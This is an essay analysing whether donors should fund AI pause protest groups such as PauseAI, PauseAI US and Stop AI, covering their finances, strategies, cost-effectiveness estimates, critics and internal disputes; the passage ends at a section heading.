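# Should Donors Fund AI Pause Protest Groups Such as PauseAI and Stop AI?

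## The groups, their money and the choice donors face

AI pause groups are small nonprofits that campaign publicly for companies to stop training more capable general-purpose AI systems until someone can show that such systems are safe. They usually want this pause to be set by a binding international treaty. Most of their leaders are motivated by existential risk, or x-risk, which is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. PauseAI, an international federation, began in the Netherlands in May 2023. PauseAI US is a separate American charity with its own leader, staff and budget. Stop AI, also American, began in 2024 and uses civil disobedience. All of them need donations, but people who share their fears about AI disagree over whether giving to them does more good than giving to research or policy organisations, or does harm.

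Much of this argument takes place on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good. Late in the year, people post about where they are giving and why, and organisations time their appeals to coincide. When PauseAI US appealed on the Forum in November 2024, it had only enough money to last until the end of December. Greg Colbourn gave one bitcoin, then worth about $90,000, arguing that humanity was unlikely to survive the next five to ten years without a global moratorium. Michael Dickens wanted both PauseAI and PauseAI US to have more money, but had a limited budget and asked how to choose between them. Dickens was asking about the marginal donation, meaning the next sum a donor gives, judged by what it adds to what others already give.

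The sums are small enough that one donor's decision can matter. PauseAI US raised $100,000 in that round on the fundraising site Manifund, more than a third of its costs for 2025, and most of it was bitcoin from Colbourn. The group was short of money because the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large AI safety funder financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn, had given it nothing in its main round. Few funders of that size support public protest, so the staff's jobs depend on individual donors.

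### PauseAI and its national groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started PauseAI as a server on the chat platform Discord. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025), from the newsletter Transformer, traces PauseAI's demand to a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Volunteers elsewhere set up their own groups, and by mid-2026 there were more than fifteen national groups. For most of that time, about twenty people shared the leadership, and different ones attended each meeting. In December 2025, a small paid executive team took over under Maxime Fournes, who had left a career in deep learning and worked unpaid on PauseAI for two years, mostly building its French chapter. Meindertsma now sits on the board.

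*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a June 2026 funding appeal by da Rui and Fournes, gives the fullest account of the new organisation. Chapters run their own work but agree to a common charter, public positions and code of conduct, and the global team can withdraw their licence to use the name. PauseAI always calls for an international treaty, never for one country to stop alone. It expects to achieve this by building a constituency, meaning voters organised enough on an issue for politicians to notice and count them. The federation mostly leaves drafting policy to others.

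In an ordinary month, about 200 people apply to volunteer with PauseAI. Volunteers hold online calls, hand out flyers, write to their representatives and sometimes meet them. PauseAI's Activoice tool lets a supporter send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to a new city, helps people there run their first event, and then brings them into a monthly call with the other local groups. One of the founders of PauseAI Australia recalls spending about six hours on a first cold email to a politician and being "woeful" at the first meeting. The chapter now gives newcomers sample emails and can send an experienced volunteer along.

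PauseAI UK has the most visible finances of any chapter. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher and doctoral student at Oxford, directs it, and Matilda da Rui, the co-author of the global appeal, is deputy director. In its 2026 appeal, PauseAI UK lists a conference at the European Parliament, a London march of around 300 people to Google DeepMind's headquarters, and an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive signed by more than 60 politicians. Da Rui and Fournes list the same three among the federation's achievements. Both groups can fairly claim them, since the global body paid for the British staff, but a donor comparing track records should count each event once. Da Rui and Fournes also acknowledge that chapters ran most of the public events of early 2026 and that most of the planning predates the new executive team. Those events are therefore better evidence about the volunteers than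 about the team a new gift would fund.

### PauseAI US, and why it is separate

Holly Elmore founded and runs PauseAI US. She trained as an evolutionary biologist, organised EA groups at Harvard and researched wild animal welfare before turning to AI. The group asks for the same treaty as PauseAI, but in its 2024 appeal it expected most of the benefit to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. On that view, a campaign for a full pause can do good even if it never wins one, because it makes milder safety laws look moderate.

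For the first half of 2025 it planned a protest every quarter, flyering and a social event every month, and at least two lobbying events. Felix De Simone, its organising director, works in Washington, where he spoke to 16 congressional offices between August and November 2024 and aimed to reach more than 50 others in the following six months. He also runs workshops where members of the public write to their representatives. By mid-2026 one of the three employees said the top priority was getting volunteers around the country to meet congressional staff in their home districts. PauseCon, the movement's training conference, teaches the same skills. The summary of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* mentions sign-making, lobbying practice, a protest, and local organisers who recruit at festivals and keep following up with the same representative.

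Elmore told Dickens on Manifund that the groups were separate for a legal reason. PauseAI US lobbies, which American law regulates closely, and a national body can follow those rules more easily than a branch of a foreign one. Elmore also wanted to hire employees to coordinate unpaid volunteers, whereas Meindertsma wanted to pay volunteers stipends. Elmore said that PauseAI US was better run and would grow better, but admitted to bias. That comparison is partly out of date, because PauseAI had no full-time employees then and has since hired a paid team. Da Rui and Fournes's appeal describes PauseAI US only as a distinct entity. In a comment under it, Dave Kasten complained that nobody could judge one organisation without a fuller account of how closely the two had worked at the start.

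Because the two groups are separate, money given to one does not reach the other. The separation also matters for tax, because PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3), the type of American nonprofit whose donors can deduct their gifts. That status influences some donors. Caleb Biddulph, weighing a gift in the same comment thread, leaned towards PauseAI US partly because most of the money was already in a donor-advised fund, an account that pays out to charities.

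According to PauseAI, Stop AI formed because PauseAI's leaders would not let Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter take illegal direct action. Stop AI's members have since blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since that group began, but Stop AI's actions can still affect it through the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates.

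### Income, budgets and runway

PauseAI has published two totals that do not obviously agree. Da Rui and Fournes say that the federation has done all its work since 2023 on less than $600,000. Its donors page shows about €715,000, including about €423,000 from FLI in 2025. Most likely the smaller figure is spending and the larger one is income, with the difference still in the bank when the appeal went out. Longterm Wiki, a machine-made reference site, also gives 715,000 as the total to December 2025, but in dollars. If dollars are right, PauseAI had about $115,000 left, which would last four to five months on its smallest budget. That is consistent with its statement in June that it had four months of funding left. If euros are right, it had more money left, which matches the statement less closely. These estimates use round numbers, and only the accounts would settle the question.

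Either way, PauseAI depends heavily on one donor. FLI's gift is about three fifths of the total, and da Rui and Fournes want to hire a fundraiser so that the organisation is "never again one grant away from closing".

PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. The global body paid for all of it until the federation decided that chapters should become separate legal entities and raise their own money. Miller warned in *One year of PauseAI UK* that this support would stop at the end of June 2026 and that the chapter had no money to keep operating after that. The chapter's appeal on Manifund reports about £13,000 from individuals in two months. At that pace, individual donations would cover roughly three quarters of the chapter's costs.

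PauseAI US has grown more steadily. In late 2024 its annual budget was just under $300,000, including $260,000 for salaries. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore projected $440,000 for 2026 and hoped to raise $1 million to build up runway and hire beyond a staff of three.

| Group | Income or budget | Runway, as last reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Under $600,000 spent since 2023; about €715,000 raised, of which FLI gave about €423,000 | To October 2026 | da Rui and Fournes; PauseAI's donors page |
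| PauseAI US | $440,000 projected for 2026; goal of $1 million | No date given | *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* |
| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 a year | About three months at minimal spending | Miller; PauseAI UK |
| Stop AI | No figure established | No figure established | None |

Da Rui and Fournes set out what PauseAI would do at three levels of funding. About $300,000 a year would let it survive, keeping its executive team and holding two PauseCons a year, no bigger than before. With about $1 million, it would hire an operations director, a policy director, a fundraising director and two regional organisers, give new chapters real seed money, and start building an organised presence in Asia, where it has none. About $3.5 million would pay for five regional organisers instead of two, senior public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU, a content team, a chief of staff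 and its first paid campaigns. Support for chapters would grow roughly tenfold.

Below $300,000 in funding, a small gift helps keep PauseAI running, at $25,000 a month. Above that, it pays for growth, which is harder to judge in advance. An older PauseAI roadmap, written when nearly everyone was a volunteer and the group had about €90,000 in the bank, included a policy director in its €600,000 scenario. *A new phase for PauseAI* advertised the post in 2025, and the $1 million plan of 2026 lists it again. A single vacancy may not mean much, but a donor could reasonably ask what happened to it.

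It is unclear whether PauseAI closed its October funding gap. The June figures are half a year old, so prospective donors should ask for a current balance to help them judge whether their money would save the organisation from closure or add to what another funder has already given to save it.

### The scale of the rest of AI safety funding

A new round of appeals appeared in late November 2026. One of them, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), collects descriptions of the grassroots groups, most of which the groups wrote themselves and nobody checked independently. Vael Gates considers grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety given its urgency. Gates says the shortage affects both 501(c)(3) charities and 501(c)(4)s, nonprofits that can lobby without the charities' limits but whose donors get no tax deduction. Gates wants the money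 to arrive within weeks, because the chance to slow AI down may be short and groups take time to turn money into results. Gates also warns that groups used to scarcity stop attempting ambitious things even when they get the opportunity.

Gates founded one of these groups, Humans in Control, in January 2026, and so is not a neutral judge. The organisation, led by Jon Warnow since August, aims to make AI safeguards matter in the 2028 American election and is also raising money. Donors who favour public campaigning now have options besides the groups with "pause" or "stop" in their names.

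Research organisations work with much larger sums. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It supports Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That is sixty times what PauseAI says it has spent since it was founded. FAR.AI, another research group, announced a year's fundraising of over $30 million, with Coefficient Giving again among the backers (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Even PauseAI's most ambitious annual budget is smaller than the $3.9 million that the research group Forethought requested to expand its work until mid-2027 (*2025 Fundraiser*, 2025). A gift of $50,000 would hardly register at Redwood but would keep PauseAI running for two months, though this doesn't prove that the protest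 groups deserve more.

The gap could soon widen. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan says this depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, which Anthropic has since done. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes behind the older funders, including Tallinn's, also depend heavily on AI, so that a crash would reduce most of the field's money at once. Biddulph had been looking for somewhere to give that would not soon receive a lot of Anthropic money, and thought PauseAI US might qualify, given what Elmore says about Anthropic's employees.

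## The case for funding pause groups

Supporters of the pause groups argue in four steps. First, companies may build AI systems far more capable than humans before researchers learn to make the systems' goals reliably match what people want. Second, governments could buy time by slowing or stopping development. Third, even politicians who accept this do little unless voters push them. Fourth, organising those voters is cheap, but almost nobody funds it. A donor who doubts only the third step might fund an organisation that briefs politicians, while one who doubts the first might fund research.

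### Research or policy

Michael Dickens, the donor who was choosing between PauseAI and PauseAI US, set out the first two steps in detail in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024). Dickens could not see how researchers would solve alignment in time unless it turned out to be easy, and was 80% confident that policy was the more promising approach. Political support for regulation had come as a surprise. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, passed the state legislature that year and failed only because the governor vetoed it.

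Dickens then built a rough model to compare giving to research with giving to policy. In the model, a donation to research matters only if everyone else's spending would have stopped just short of the cost of solving alignment, just as one vote matters only if the others are tied. Dickens's median guesses were that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion, a gap so wide that a donation to research looks worthless.

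In Dickens's model, a research donation has value because the cost of solving alignment and the amount that will be spent on it are both very uncertain. The model uses fat-tailed distributions, which leave a real chance that alignment costs far less than $100 billion or that spending goes far above $1 billion. All of the donation's value comes from the overlap between these two ranges, where it could determine whether enough is spent. If Dickens had used normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare, the chance of a donation making that difference would have been extremely small.

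A simplified version with invented spreads shows how much this matters. Suppose the best guess is that alignment costs 100 times what the world will spend, and the possible multiples form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If one standard deviation is a factor of about three, a $10 million donation on top of $1 billion in other spending has roughly a one in 860,000 chance of being decisive. If it is a factor of ten, the chance is about one in 4,300. The extra uncertainty makes the donation about 200 times as valuable, even though the best guess is the same.

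The same arithmetic can also favor research over policy. If alignment will probably cost about as much as the world will spend on it anyway, researchers have even odds of solving it without government action. The chance that research funding is decisive then rises more than sevenfold, to about one in 580. Dickens's model put policy only about three times ahead of research, so a change of that size could reverse the result. Dickens found such a reversal at near-even odds, but somewhat more pessimistic inputs put policy more than a thousand times ahead.

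In the simplified version, the chance that $10 million is decisive depends on why the odds are even. If they are even because funders have raised spending a hundredfold, $10 million is a tiny share of the total, and that chance falls to about one in 58,000. So an expected increase in AI money for research is not in itself a reason to add to it.

Dickens calls the inputs "made-up numbers" and had decided in favor of policy over research before building the model. If the model had supported research instead, Dickens would have adjusted it first, and changed position only if no reasonable version supported policy. The threefold advantage is therefore not independent evidence for policy. The model is more useful for showing donors what they disagree about, which is largely how likely researchers are to succeed without government help. It compares research with policy in general, so it gives no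 reason to prefer a protest group to a think tank.

By November 2025 Dickens was more confident that a pause was the right goal, but did not expect the campaign for one to succeed. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) puts the risk of catastrophe at around 50% and calls pause advocacy the "least-bad plan", though it says there is no strong argument for that ranking. Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, mainly because it was small and ran protests and letter-writing campaigns that few others would. Its protests had produced no big visible effects in the past year, which Dickens took as weak evidence against them. Dickens thought most of their expected value came from a small chance that they would suddenly grow, perhaps after an accident made many more people worry about AI.

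Dickens does not appear to have published a donation post for 2026, though both earlier ones were out by late November. In April 2026 Dickens still thought that PauseAI US and similar charities were short of money, but was unsure whether that would be true a year later.

### Why politicians who agree may not act

Da Rui and Fournes focus on the third step. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, mostly believes it, and does nothing. To act, she would have to confront an industry that her own government is courting, over an issue her voters never write to her about. Fournes, who once worked in finance, compares her to a fund manager whose clients would forgive losses when the whole market falls but would leave if other funds were doing fine. If enough voters are openly worried about AI, the politician no longer takes the risk alone.

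At PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. This is weak evidence, because asking for public support is also a polite way to put a campaigner off. Similarly, when a founder of the Australian chapter first met with a politician's staff, the staff said that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although about four fifths of people in surveys were concerned about its downsides.

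To explain PauseAI's part in changing this, da Rui and Fournes use a scheme by Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements. Moyer thought that a lasting movement needs people in four roles:

- **Citizens** understand the problem and make it normal to worry about it. Da Rui and Fournes include scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton here.
- **Reformers** work inside institutions, briefing politicians and drafting policy, as the campaign group ControlAI does.
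- **Rebels** force the issue onto the public agenda through defiance. Stop AI's blockades fit this role.
- **Change agents** organise the citizens. This is the role PauseAI claims, and it says its protests are a way to show how many people care.

Da Rui and Fournes call the scheme a heuristic. It explains how PauseAI could help other groups, but it cannot show that organising is the role that most needs money.

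They also draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Unity could be a problem, because a director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other harms from AI. PauseAI Australia therefore keeps its message to politicians focused on extinction, but some members may stop pushing if a government deals with their other complaints first.

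ControlAI's results in Britain cast doubt on the third step. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the group briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little over a year and that 112 backed its campaign, which talks openly about extinction and calls for binding regulation. ControlAI gets politicians' attention with cold emails, which suggests that a good briefing can win their public support without a mass movement. But endorsing a campaign is much easier for a politician than voting for a law that a powerful industry opposes, so voters may still be needed at that later stage.

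Where the voters live also matters. The most advanced AI comes from the United States and China, and PauseAI organises in neither. One reader of its appeal liked the strategy but didn't donate, mainly for this reason. The reader guessed, admittedly without evidence, that a treaty was three times as likely to go through if it started with American policymakers as with Australian ones. A volunteer replied that countries outside the rivalry, such as Indonesia and Singapore, could propose terms that neither power would see as surrender. Donors who find the reader more convincing have a reason to prefer PauseAI US.

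### The order against Claude Fable

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the most capable AI models, which Anthropic had released only days before. There had been no visible public campaign for such a restriction. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government cited national security. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company shut off both models for all customers to comply.

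The government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found and that could help people discover software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities in the demonstration as minor and says that other public models could find them too. There were also doubts about the government's motive. Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, reported that the order had surprised analysts and technology experts. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the government had backed down on Fable 5 by 30 June and the model was widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only for a small group of approved American organisations.

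Someone from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, commented on PauseAI's appeal that the order was a counterexample, since policymakers had acted without a constituency. The commenter suspected that anyone in AI safety with contacts in the White House had much more leverage than a movement. PauseAI's team conceded that it would be too strong to say politicians never act without public pressure. But they argued that a lasting international pause needs organised support because it would go against both the industry's interests and governments' desire to lead in AI. They added that another administration can undo an overnight order just as quickly.

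The order didn't last long, which supports that reply. It was also far from a pause, because it limited who could use two finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones. But it took a frontier model away from every customer almost immediately, which is more than any protest has achieved. This should probably raise a donor's opinion of work aimed at officials.

Da Rui and Fournes also acknowledge that countries reached earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency. They expect AI to be harder because companies and governments have so much more to gain from continuing. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it.

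### What letters to politicians might achieve

Letter-writing is the only part of this work for which anyone has tried to estimate a cost per result. Dickens's *Writing Your Representatives* relies on two randomised trials in which volunteers contacted some state legislators about a bill but not others. An average of three messages per legislator raised support by 20 percentage points in New Hampshire, and phone calls raised it by 12 points in Michigan. Support rose no more among legislators who received 65 calls than among those who received 22, so extra calls may stop helping at some point.

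Dickens assumed smaller effects than these to be cautious, then used congressional records to estimate how often a small shift in votes would change the result. Dickens multiplied that chance by the shift per message and the number of legislators to get the value of one message. For Congress, Dickens adjusted for population and doubled the number of messages needed, because its members probably hear more from the public. Changing one outcome takes a median of 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress.

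| Legislature | Median cost to change one outcome | Mean cost | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | $440,000 | $130,000 | $31,000 to $3.8 million |
| California | $3.1 million | $930,000 | $220,000 to $27 million |
| US Congress | $58 million | $17 million | $4 million to $500 million |

The means are lower because Dickens averages the results per dollar, so a small chance that letters work extremely well has a large effect. The same effect made research donations worthwhile in the 2024 model. Dickens finds it perverse that more uncertainty makes an intervention look better, and is unsure which figure to use.

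Donors cannot simply buy results at these prices, because the cost is the value of the volunteers' own time, about $26 per message, and Dickens assumes that they earn more than average. A donor to PauseAI US pays for staff who recruit and train volunteers, and it is unknown how many extra messages each dollar produces. The trials also covered only one bill each. A New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people and may notice three emails, while members of Congress were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013.

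The type of message may matter as well. In a 2011 survey that Dickens cites, senior congressional staff ranked in-person visits above individual letters, and lobbyists above form letters. Dickens suspects that staff exaggerate constituents' influence because that is what people want to hear, but if the staff answered honestly, PauseAI US is right to concentrate on meetings in home districts. Da Rui and Fournes think politicians pay more attention to the number of messages than to how well they are written, which would favour PauseAI's one-minute email tool.

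In May 2025, PauseAI US campaigned against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July. Many state officials and child safety groups also opposed the ban, and no single group's letters could have decided such a lopsided vote. Letters might have mattered earlier, while senators were making up their minds. To find out, a donor would need to know how many letters each senator received and how that senator had planned to vote.

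Dickens's estimate implies that 19,000 messages have a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress. Dickens still thinks message campaigns may be the most important thing PauseAI US does. Dickens also thinks a $58 million campaign that won a federal version of California's AI safety law would probably be worth the money, though it is "not an obvious call".

### Asking for a pause to win milder laws

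Holly Elmore hopes to move the Overton window, which could happen without changing any particular vote. She complains that many effective altruists see PauseAI US as a desperate bet on a full international pause and overlook its effect on lesser measures. A politician who wants mandatory safety tests can present them as a compromise if other people are publicly demanding a halt, but has one of the most extreme positions in the debate if even the boldest campaigners ask only for tests.

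PauseAI relies less on this argument. Da Rui and Fournes leave stretching the Overton window to radical activists. They say they chose the pause because a movement needs one clear demand, and they think a precise demand is harder for companies to co-opt. They too expect their supporters to help with lesser measures, such as an international AI agency.

PauseAI gives one example of a politician moving towards a milder version of its demand. After the Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, suggested extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to restrict development above certain levels of capability under some conditions. This is what we would expect if Elmore's argument is right, but PauseAI itself is the source for the link to the conference, and Benifei may have favoured the idea already.

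The argument is stronger for donors who think milder laws would reduce the risk. Someone who expects safety tests to work has a reason to fund PauseAI US even if they think a pause is impossible. But Dickens's best guess is that milder AI laws will not prevent extinction, and a donor who agrees should value them mainly as a step towards something stronger. In a September 2025 report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens looked briefly at past regulation and found that weak rules led to stronger ones more often than not, though some examples went the other way.

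### What the lack of funding shows

The fourth step is that almost nobody pays for this work, and some of the evidence for it is numerical. Dickens's report cites an estimate that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. Its summary says, based on quick estimates, that turning safety ideas into policy gets less than a tenth as much funding as research.

Low funding matters because the first money in a field usually pays for the best opportunities. Dickens suggests, as a rough rule, that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already there. Work with a tenth of research's funding would then do ten times as much good per dollar, if it were equally promising to begin with. If it were only a twentieth as promising, research would be twice as good a use of the money. Pause groups may also be short of money because other funders looked at them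 and decided they were not promising.

Elmore explains the refusals differently, writing in a 2024 appeal that Open Philanthropy would not fund PauseAI US "for political reasons" and that being a political organisation excluded it from many other sources as well. If a funder refuses a grant to protect its own reputation, the refusal is weak evidence about how much good the money would do. But Elmore is not neutral, and a funder that fears political trouble may also think the trouble would harm AI safety as a whole.

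She also points out that early donations of $400 to $10,000 allowed her to leave her job and set up the organisation, whereas gifts that small would make little difference to an established fund. That was a strong argument for the first donations, but it is weaker now that PauseAI US is an established charity with paid staff.

The funders' record is also mixed. Dickens wrote in November 2025 that PauseAI US got no support from grantmakers, but Elmore has named both FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers. FLI has also paid for much of PauseAI's work. At least two funders that care about AI risk have therefore given these groups money, even though the Survival and Flourishing Fund left PauseAI US out of its main round in 2024. This makes it harder to believe that every informed funder has rejected the pause groups, or that none has noticed them.

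It is just as hard to tell whether the groups are small because they lack money or because people do not want to join them. The commenter from CeSIA pointed out that FLI's statement on superintelligence attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and wondered whether people who want a pause are reluctant to associate with the group. PauseAI replied that FLI spent $17 million in 2024 and could reach more people. PauseAI's French chapter offers some evidence that people will join when somebody organises them. It has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, and it started ten new local groups in the first half of 2026.

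## The case for giving elsewhere, and why large funders hold back

People who would rather give elsewhere have different reasons. Some think a pause is a bad goal. Some want a pause but doubt that these groups will make one more likely. Others accept that the groups do useful work but think the same money would do more elsewhere. Supporters need to answer each objection differently. Showing that PauseAI runs its chapters cheaply will not persuade someone who expects a pause to do harm. Someone who already wants a treaty needs evidence that the groups are competent rather than more arguments that AI is dangerous.

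### Doubts about the pause itself

Carl Shulman, an influential researcher in EA, argued early in the debate that a pause would achieve much more if it came later. He feared that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, would use up the world's willingness to stop before the dangers were greatest. A commenter in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a thread of Elmore's short posts on the EA Forum, also quotes him calling a pause a poor use of political influence. Shulman would rather ask governments to support alignment research and supervise AI companies.

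Elmore replied that Shulman had since told her he meant a pause by one country alone, which PauseAI does not ask for. The commenter agreed that Shulman was warmer about a binding agreement among the great powers, but thought he would still want it later. Elmore also argued that nobody can time a treaty that precisely, so campaigners have to start asking now. That is a good answer to donors who worry only about timing, since a treaty would probably take years to negotiate. It is less convincing to someone who thinks early campaigning will alienate people who might have backed a pause later. Elmore expects the idea to become more popular as people get used to it, but neither side offered evidence.

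Other critics worry that the West would pause AI development while China continued. PauseAI asks for a treaty partly to avoid this. Da Rui and Fournes point out that leading Chinese scientists have signed international warnings about AI, but also mention reports that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres.

Another objection, to delay itself, is that people alive today might die before they could benefit from advanced AI. One reply on the EA Forum was that this argument works only if the chance of extinction is below about 0.1%, or if future generations count for very little.

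A donor who still thinks a pause would be harmful should not fund any of these groups, however well they are run.

### Where the groups work, and who joins them

One reader guessed at a threefold penalty for starting a treaty outside the US. If that guess is right and the penalty applies to every supporter, PauseAI would have to organise people at a third of PauseAI US's cost per supporter to do as much good per dollar. It may well manage that, since its spending over three years is not much more than PauseAI US's budget for 2026 alone. But a donor can't tell without comparable counts of active supporters.

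Da Rui and Fournes reply that some government has to convene the negotiations, as Britain did for the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. A PauseAI Australia director adds that Australia has good relations with the US and trades heavily with China. Foreign chapters could plausibly help in these ways, but the US and China would still have to sign a treaty. The director originally put the chance of a treaty at about 15% and has since raised that estimate, though not to anywhere near 50%.

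A movement could also create public pressure and then lose control of it. One commenter on PauseAI's appeal relayed a worry from a private group chat that AI companies might form a consortium to regulate themselves, win a say over which research may continue, and then shut down all research but their own. The commenter cited the Interstate Commerce Commission as a precedent, since it was supposed to protect the American public from the railroads but may have ended up helping the railroads suppress competition.

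The commenter still favours campaigning for a halt, and another reader answered that even a sham consortium would leave fewer companies racing than no regulation at all. Dickens thinks private lobbying on AI has already gone in directions its backers did not want, so avoiding a mass movement does not prevent this. Da Rui hopes that a precise demand and members trained to expect industry tricks will protect PauseAI. As an example, the Australian director said that when one chapter proposed ethical investment guidelines for AI, a representative of another chapter who had worked on climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use them for the equivalent of greenwashing.

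A more immediate danger is that these groups will drift into general anti-AI feeling. PauseAI Australia's director estimates that about half of its recruits are mainly worried about harms other than extinction. An attendee at the February 2026 march in London, who was glad that PauseAI existed and was considering a donation, said PauseAI's own speaker did not mention extinction. The attendee had noticed the same omission in British campaigns to contact members of Parliament.

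The attendee also disputed the claim in da Rui and Fournes's appeal that people who came to the march because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at an assembly afterwards. The attendee remembered tables of about eight people listing their various concerns, and nobody changing their mind. The organisers had agreed on the demand before the march began. If the claim is wrong, the error is small, but donors who cannot attend these events depend on such reports.

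PauseAI deliberately recruits people through concerns other than extinction, though leaving extinction out of a speech at a joint march may be a courtesy to groups that campaign on other harms. Its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses fear of unemployment to start conversations about catastrophic risk. In France, the campaign produced an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers and brought in six partner organisations. Whether it helps with extinction risk depends on how many recruits come to care about that risk, which PauseAI could find out by surveying them when they join and again six months later.

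PauseAI's safeguards include its common charter and revocable licences. Local groups also pass regional press requests to their national chapter, which refers the important ones to the global communications director. In June 2026, the global team had not finished taking control of chapters' web domains and social media channels. These rules can keep chapter leaders on message, but they have little effect on why supporters write to politicians or what politicians conclude from the letters.

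The commenter from CeSIA gave a better reply, arguing that a public movement about AI is coming anyway and that if PauseAI does not lead it, a group focused on jobs or copyright will. On this view, PauseAI should be compared with the movement that would exist without it, and even a half-committed membership could be an improvement.

Some policy professionals doubt that amateurs can help at all. One critic on the EA Forum compared AI policy to a professional football match in which the other players have to guard against a beginner's mistakes. A PauseAI supporter answered that none of the professionals was even trying to score. Another commenter called this completely false but could not say more. Donors will find such claims hard to check, because much of the best work with officials may be confidential. PauseAI's German chapter, however, cites briefings with more than 40 members of the Bundestag.

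### Disputes over conduct and a shared name

In February 2024 Elmore organised a protest calling on OpenAI to stop working with the Pentagon. OpenAI had recently removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. Mikhail Samin objected in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024) that the announcement did not explain what the Pentagon work was. OpenAI was developing open-source cybersecurity tools with a defence research agency and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. Samin had raised the problem with Elmore beforehand, and afterwards met three protesters who were surprised to learn these details.

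Elmore admitted to a different mistake. She had written that OpenAI had changed its charter, when it had changed its usage policy, a much less important document. She spent hours correcting that and said her first employee would check all future communications. On Samin's main point, she later said she had not expected readers to assume the work involved weapons, and regretted the misunderstanding. But she rejected any suggestion that PauseAI US should answer to the EA community.

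Later that year, Samin advised against donating to either PauseAI or PauseAI US, but considered PauseAI the better of the two. Its leaders had corrected an exaggerated claim about AI hacking on their website after Samin spoke to them. Samin was also raising money from the same donors for another organisation. Dickens read the exchange, thought the error less serious than Samin did, and kept PauseAI US among five favourite charities. A single misleading announcement from almost three years ago is weak evidence about the group today. A donor could learn more by checking a few of its recent press releases.

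Dave Kasten objects to how Elmore treats other people who work on AI safety. He says she has repeatedly attacked him on social media for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present, and has compared him to a supporter of slavery. He also says she has attacked people who lobby Congress for AI safety, and that this makes it hard for others to work with her group. An employee of PauseAI US replied that Elmore's posts were not the group's priority, but agreed with her that joining an AI company is wrong. Elmore has written that there is "no 'right' way" to tell people this, because they do not want to hear it. Caleb Biddulph read her posts while considering a donation and thought having someone like her around was probably good on balance.

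A donor's practical concern is whether the quarrels will drive away allies that PauseAI US needs. They have already driven away PauseAI, which by the start of September 2026 had publicly withdrawn its support for Elmore's leadership. The announcement, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, treats attacks on people's character as incompatible with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on extinction risk from AI, commented that in PauseAI's place he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change its name. Other commenters thought less of PauseAI for its reasoning, since campaigners against AI companies may need to say when the companies' leaders cannot be trusted.

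When Kasten asked PauseAI for a fuller account of its history with PauseAI US, its team said that including both groups in one appeal would blur the distinction between them. Yet in early 2026 PauseAI still said PauseAI US was part of its network and listed Elmore under its national chapters. It seems fair to hold PauseAI partly responsible for that association, but not for what Elmore has written since the break.

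The public may not notice the difference between PauseAI and PauseAI US. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, described PauseAI US as a separate organisation, but the headline used only the name "Pause AI" and the photograph showed Elmore. PauseAI could change its name, though one commenter worried that this would reward the group it was trying to distance itself from.

### Why the largest funder says no

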